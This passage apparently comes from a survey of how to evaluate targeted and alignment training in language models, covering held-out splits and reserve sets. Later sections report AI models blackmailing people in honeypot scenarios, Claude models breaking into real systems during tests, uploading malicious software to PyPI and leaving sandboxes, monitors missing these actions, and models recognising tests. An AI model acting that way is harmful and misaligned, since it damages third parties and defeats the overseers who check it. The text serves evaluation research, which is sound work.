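Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy on the test ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, but was much higher on numbers from the training range. The templates were the same in training and testing, so the new numbers must have caused the difference. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and had an inherent weakness.

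The experiment doesn't establish an inherent weakness, because training on 20 consecutive numbers does little to make a model learn a rule for all numbers. In the card game, varied prompts fixed a similar failure. In the template experiment, which used numbers from 2 to 999, the model became nearly perfect with 100,000 examples. If the numbers were spread evenly, those examples covered at most a tenth of the possible pairs, so memorising pairs can't explain the whole result. It would be fairer to train on several ranges and test on another.

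Another way to look for a shortcut is to remove the feature it depends on. In the altered SQuAD paragraphs, the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, trained a small model on 700 of these examples and also tested it on versions with the sentences shuffled. The table gives F1 scores.

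| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Misleading sentence last | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 |

The share of the gap that training closed is

(T₁ − T₀) / (O₀ − T₀)

where T₀ and T₁ are the targeted scores before and after training, and O₀ is the original score before training. This gives 67% with the misleading sentence last and 28% with the sentences shuffled. More than half of the apparent repair therefore depended on the order of the sentences.

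The formula uses the score on the original test from before training, so that a later drop in that score doesn't count as progress. The difference between the first two rows shrank by 12.4 points, from 15.3 to 2.9, but 2.1 of those 12.4 points came from the lower score on ordinary SQuAD.

Chen and Tanrikulu also tried training on the 500 examples where the model's answers had varied most during an earlier training run. They argue that this makes the improvement independent of the misleading sentence's position. It helped more with shuffled paragraphs, where the score rose by 7.0 points, but the score rose by 12.4 points when the misleading sentence came last, so position still seems to matter.

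A pretrained language model may also recover quickly because it already had the ability but wasn't using it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher. Wang and Heckel then trained every model with RL, first on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

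The lead almost disappeared. The second stage can't supply correct answers that the model never produces, so the original model must have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept an advantage, which suggests that their training had added something more.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also account for most of the improvement, as it did in the GSM8K test by Atreja and colleagues. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), code-writing models lost an average of 78.2% of their success when their inputs changed slightly before fine-tuning. They lost 12.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered examples and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered ones.

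The items were chosen because the model failed them, so the evaluator should also rerun the untrained model to see how many it passes on a second try. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) collected questions on which models had given up a right answer under persuasion. When models were tested on such questions again, GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion in 60.1% of cases in one setup, before any extra training. Models had failed these questions only under particular conditions, so a high score after training would be weak evidence on its own.

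### No recovery

If training doesn't help, the model may have had too few examples. BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well on the numerical templates, so an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 might well have wrongly blamed the model.

Training can also stop too soon. Liu and colleagues stopped when accuracy on the original development data hadn't improved for five passes. This helps protect the model's existing abilities, but it can end training while the model is still improving on the targeted items. But they also tried several learning rates, which control the size of each update, and reported the one with the best targeted score. This choice favours recovery, so the lack of recovery on spelling errors is more convincing.

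The evaluator can test the model on the items it trained on. If the model still gets them wrong, the evaluator should try more passes or another learning rate before concluding that the model can't learn the task. If the model gets them right but fails on new ones, it has probably memorised them, and more varied examples may help.

The result also depends on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on the same maths benchmark differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so one unsuccessful training attempt is weak evidence that a model can't learn something.

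The training examples must also contain something the model can use in the test. *GDPevo* (2026) describes a benchmark of business tasks that spreads individual rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. The model could copy the whole test procedure if the training tasks demonstrated it, but a lack of improvement would be uninformative if they had nothing in common with the test.

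### Learning the tests instead of the task

A developer who keeps the extra training as a permanent repair needs to know how far the improvement extends. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) studied this using BERT models and the CheckList tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. The models were trained on part of each test suite, leaving out one specific behaviour, a whole ability such as negation, or a whole type of test.

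To keep a model from scoring well by sacrificing its ordinary work, they combined the targeted pass rate s with ordinary performance a:

G = 2sa / (s + a)

A model that passed every targeted test but had an ordinary accuracy of 10% would get a combined score of 18%. The table gives the combined scores averaged over all the training methods.

| Left out of training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
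|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 86.0% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| A whole ability | 78.2% | 72.2% | 46.7% |
| A type of test | 69.5% | 71.6% | 43.5% |

Scores were even higher when training had covered every behaviour in the test. For reading comprehension, no method significantly improved the combined score for abilities left out of training.

Some models passed tests in absurd ways. One sentiment model, which was trained only on tests in which its answer should stay the same or shift in a given direction, labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, though only 47% were. A model that always gives the same answer will pass any test that only requires its answer not to change.

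Leaving out a single behaviour can also distort the test results if a similar one remains in the training data. For example, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model that trains on only one of these patterns may apply its answer to both, and so do worse on the other than if it had trained on neither. Leaving out the whole ability, including both patterns, avoids this.

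Mixing in ordinary examples prevented much of the damage. Average performance on the ordinary tests was 67.5% when the last stage of training used only targeted items, and 88.0% when it also used ordinary examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth still advised against training on targeted tests with the methods available at the time.

A table of how training on each kind of failure affects the others can reveal unwanted side effects. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues studied a RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables of facts. They trained it on 500 statements with one kind of change, then tested it on all five kinds. The table shows four of them.

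| Extra training | Original test | Typing errors | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 57.3% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Typing errors | 75.3% | 59.2% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| Negation | 66.9% | 52.8% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Places | 55.8% | 47.4% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| 500 of each kind | 72.6% | 57.0% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 80.5% |

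Training on numbers helped with places almost as much as training on places did. The model may have learned to check details against the table. But in the examples Gupta and colleagues give, changing either the number or the place turns a true statement into a contradiction, so a model that answered "contradiction" more often would also improve on both. The lower scores on the original test fit this second explanation. Separate scores for true and contradictory statements would help show which explanation is right.

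Newer language models face the same problem with instruction-following tests. IFEval, a popular benchmark, uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Developers often generate training data from the same kinds. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 58 new kinds. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the new test.

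Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had strongly overfitted to IFEval. Their comparison can't show how strongly, because they also chose the new instructions to be challenging. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question, which is harder than keeping to a sentence limit.

Their training experiments are more informative. In one, the training prompts set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set a maximum of between 1 and 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test's for each instruction consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own ranges. Models trained on wider ranges that included the test's did as well as these or better.

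RL on IFEval's instructions and 29 other kinds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the new test from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar instructions. *VerIF* (2025) also reports improvement on most of IFEval's instruction types after RL on only five types. But the first model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task.

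### Splitting by template and failure type

A targeted set becomes part of development once it guides training, even if the developer never trains on its items, because they will keep the changes that raise the score on it. New items from the same templates are then a weak test, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes such items as nearly in-distribution.

The developer should therefore decide what to hold out before training. For the model that always uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity, the options include:

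| Held out | Example of a test item | What a good score makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A familiar problem with a new height | The model memorised the training items |
| Values | A gravity of 15 m/s² after training on 3 to 8 | The repair works only for familiar values |
| Templates | A stone falling down a well, after training on towers | The repair depends on the wording |
| Failure types | A spring with an unusual stiffness | The repair applies only to gravity |

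To split by template, the developer assigns each template to either training or testing before generating any items. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) used four templates for each of 12 categories. The researchers trained a model on three templates per category, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each template had been used for testing. Average accuracy was 90.0% on familiar templates and 82.4% on new ones.

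Different templates may still share a source question. GSM-Symbolic has templates at three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) first split the templates into two groups separately at each level. As a result, at least 28 of the roughly 35 source questions in one group also appeared in the other group at a different level. The paper had to redo the analysis after splitting by source question.

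The effect of such overlap varies, so an evaluator has no standard correction to subtract from a published score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. When questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split, one detector's score rose from 0.765 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and another's rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. Part of the rise may come from a second difference between the two tests. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), keeping identical purchases on the same side of the split lowered a fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.4 and 4.1 points on two datasets. A method that copies the label of the most similar training item lost 8.6 and 8.0 points.

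To split by failure type, the developer can train a separate model for each type, leaving that type out of the model's training data. This tests the training method, but not a final model trained on all the types. Testing the final model requires a new type of failure.

### Reserve sets

Even a well-separated test loses value with repeated use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out set as one way that test information reaches a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 200 items, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so if the scores were independent, the best would be about 76% by luck. Versions of the same model usually make similar mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing the best score still exaggerates the improvement.

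The developer needs a development set for everyday use and a reserve set for rare decisions, such as whether to release the model. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the training examples writes the reserve set, using new templates and at least one new failure type. The developer should record each use of the reserve set. If a result leads them to change the model, the reserve set has become development data and they need a new one. An alignment evaluation also becomes development data if they train against it, and they need to replace it too.

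## Alignment training tested outside its training scenarios

Developers also use alignment training to make models behave as intended when they deceive people, break rules or do harm in pursuit of a goal. The effect of this training is hard to test, because a model that has learned not to commit blackmail in one kind of story may still do harm in a situation that no test covers.

### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

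In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system that can read a company's emails learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behavior.

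The experiments used three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for crimes. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the study, so their pretraining data could not have included it. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over the three scenarios.

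| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Claude wrote the similar scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which it didn't take the harmful action. Training on these responses helped surprisingly little. To get better answers, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to work openly within established rules, and removed them before training. The new responses explained why the harmful action was wrong, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the opportunity. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 responses, so the better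 answers account for the improvement from 15% to 3%.

The training answers in the first dataset weren't good enough, but an evaluator using inoculation might have stopped after that dataset and concluded that the model had a fundamental weakness.

In the advice data, a user asks the model what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. When the model was trained on the original answers instead, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Making the training data different from the test wasn't enough, and the quality of the answers mattered here too.

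Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar scenarios brought no matching improvement there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Both models misbehaved in about 1% of the honeypots, so testing on the honeypots alone would not have shown this difference.

The wider assessment is also the fairer comparison because the researchers had used the honeypot scores to judge many datasets, so the honeypots were development data.

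Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on the similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Other training data with little resemblance to the test also helped. In another experiment, a mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't focus on blackmail. Even adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary chats about harmful requests made honeypot scores improve slightly faster. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools,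 while the honeypots tested how the model acted on its own.

### How training can weaken a test

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make the test worse at detecting a wider problem. Suppose 20 of 100 models tend to break rules under pressure, and a blackmail test flags 16 of them and none of the others. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 (about 5%) have the problem.

Now suppose the developers first train all 100 models on blackmail scenarios. Most of the 20 learn to avoid blackmail but still break rules elsewhere, and the test catches only 2 of them. Of the 98 models that pass, 18 (about 18%) have the problem. Since 20% of the models had it to begin with, passing is now almost no evidence that a model doesn't have it.

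Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test scenarios risky for this reason. Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by, because they usually don't know what a model was trained on. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether the training behind a company's alignment scores simply taught the model to game the benchmarks.

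Direct training still makes sense for a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific jailbreak, a kind of prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If the aim is to block that jailbreak, new versions of it are the right test. But Kutasov and colleagues regarded blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure, in which case training on blackmail scenarios would probably correct the blackmail without correcting the broader failure.

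Developers may not know whether a fault is narrow or broad, but a reserve set of quite different situations can help them find out. If the targeted score improves after training but the reserve score doesn't, either the fault was limited to the targeted situations or the training fixed it only there. The second explanation is more likely if the reserve score was already poor before training.

### Attacks on real systems

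Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret piece of data on a practice system. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

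In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought.

Anthropic tested that explanation by changing one thing at a time. Researchers showed each piece of evidence, without the surrounding transcript, to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence but misinterpreted it while pursuing the task.

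The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding more signs that the system was real. In 88% of reruns, compared with 11% before, the model said that its target might be real, but it acted outside its permitted environment about as often, in roughly 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of reruns.

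A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time when it came last in the prompt, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. A short test that states the rule just before the decision would therefore make the model look much safer than it was in a run lasting many hours.

Anthropic's checks before release found milder forms of this behaviour but did not show that it could be so severe. None of the checks included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

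### Reproducing the incidents in simulation

Anthropic then built simulated versions, in which an automated auditor simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Others used ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or leaving its sandbox, the closed environment it is meant to stay in.

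| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The exercise reproduced Mythos 5's behaviour, and the two newest models did much better than Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7 did even better than those two, and it had attacked a real company whose name resembled its target's, downloading user records and deleting an account. A fairly low rate in the simulation therefore does not guarantee that a model is safe.

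Opus 4.7's mistake was also different. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In every harmful run of the simulated exercise, the model believed that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors.

The original incident was so serious because the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation. The reproduction's main shortcoming is that it took place in a simulation, where that belief was correct. A well-behaved model might reasonably take more risks with systems it knows are fake. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and adds that its auditor's attempts to provoke bad behaviour probably raised the rates.

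Replaying the real transcripts with other models avoids some of these difficulties but gives mixed results. Opus 5 backed off every time when replayed from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its upload, but almost never when replayed from the point where an unreleased research model began attacking its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 backed off in roughly 75–85% of replays of each of the three incidents tested. However, each model in these replays continued another model's work, and did so for only one turn.

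A third simulation copied parts of an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, in an incident involving OpenAI. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it on tasks that encourage reward hacking (earning rewards in unintended ways). That version is a useful control because it shows that the simulation can detect a model that would carry out the attack.

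A separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, raised similar questions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

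A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it expects to be judged, or worse if it treats the scenario as unreal. A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how each one responds to recognizing the test.

### From test results to real use

The overall chance of harm after release depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on what the model does in it:

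P(harm) = Σ P(situation) × P(harm | situation)

A simulation estimates only the last term, how often the model causes harm once these conditions arise, and only for the situations someone thought to include. If one task in 100,000 is both impossible and unclear about what the model may do, and the model causes harm in 33% of such tasks, harm will occur about once in 300,000 tasks. Anthropic doesn't know how often these conditions arise in use. It describes building tests that are representative of a model's behaviour after release as an open research problem, and expects this to get harder as models become more capable. It therefore also relies on monitors that watch models as they work.

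Mythos 5's training shows how tests can mislead a developer. Anthropic made two versions of the model. The first had trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The second had not trained on these tasks, and it was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

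Anthropic later used new scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning to compare the released model with a version trained on more of these obstacle tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released model had a median score of 4 and the other version had a median of 2. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses alignment tests as part of its argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. It treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent problems may be unusually hard to find.

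The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

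This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

Even perfect scores are limited evidence of alignment, because tests can easily miss rare failures and their results apply only to situations like the ones tested. Without a bound on the model's abilities, such scores can't rule out a rare catastrophic action.

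### Checking that test conversations are new

Monitors can also fail in unfamiliar situations. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it was run without the chain of thought.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure this weakness. It tests guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether it is unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that testers can rarely be sure a failure is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations that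 excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about whether a software tool had worked.

To check that the training and test sets were separate, the researchers used a language model as a judge to search samples of both for the feature that defined each test set. The feature should appear consistently in the test set and never in training. The judge usually flagged it in less than 1% of the training sample, and the researchers attributed most of those matches to the judge's mistakes. The check matters because even 0.5% of the training set would be more than 400 conversations.

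Feng and colleagues also compared the length and complexity of the conversations, in case a monitor could use either as a shortcut, and found that neither identified the test sets. As usual with pretrained models, the conversations are new only relative to the guard models' own training.

A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. On new kinds of failure, it caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 0.6% of those in which the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool, and none of those with insecure code. Its average across all seven new kinds was 31.3%. The paper reports 38.8% because it includes the familiar set in the average.

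The researchers then added two measures of how unusual a conversation is. One was perplexity, and the other was the distance between internal activations that LPDS also uses to find difficult maths problems. Together they raised the average on the new failures to 39.2%. To see whether the distance measure responded to harm or merely to novelty, the researchers tested it on harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance measure it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data that defined a usual conversation cut this to 7.6%.

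To test the effect of more varied training, Feng and colleagues took each kind of failure in turn and trained one guard model on the other six kinds together. They compared it with a group of six guard models, each trained on one of those kinds. The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming but about the same on most of the others. The benefit of variety could be larger than these results suggest, because the comparison favours the group. Each of its members may wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%.

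### Predicting failures from the training data

Predicting whether a dataset will cause misbehaviour would use fewer resources than training a model on it to find out. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 such predictions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Some datasets contain deliberate misbehaviour in one field, others contain harmless questions and answers, and the rest are ordinary training data with 0% to 50% bad examples mixed in.

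To determine which failures emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each kind of failure, with one misaligned answer per question. A failure counted as having emerged if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain. The forecasters' final test used models (the five strongest) and datasets that were both absent from the forecasters' training.

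Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one where it didn't. Seventeen leading models, working from a description and 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Models predicting the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448.

The researchers' own method scored 0.801. A language model searched each dataset for harmful patterns and rated them, and logistic regression combined the ratings with two other figures:

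p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here α is how often that kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs, γ is how consistently the data encourage it, B is the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of failure, and b is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before training. The weights w come from the training cases.

When the researchers put the same four figures in a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have given a better score of about 0.17.

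The regression relies almost entirely on B, which is the same for every kind of failure, so it is better at identifying a bad dataset than at predicting which failure the dataset will cause. A developer could use it to decide which models need closer testing, but it would help little in choosing the test scenarios.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tried showed less new misbehaviour with this filtering than without it. In open-ended conversations, which they tested with GPT-4.1 only, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, so the method remains untested on reinforcement learning, the stage in which Anthropic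 looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.
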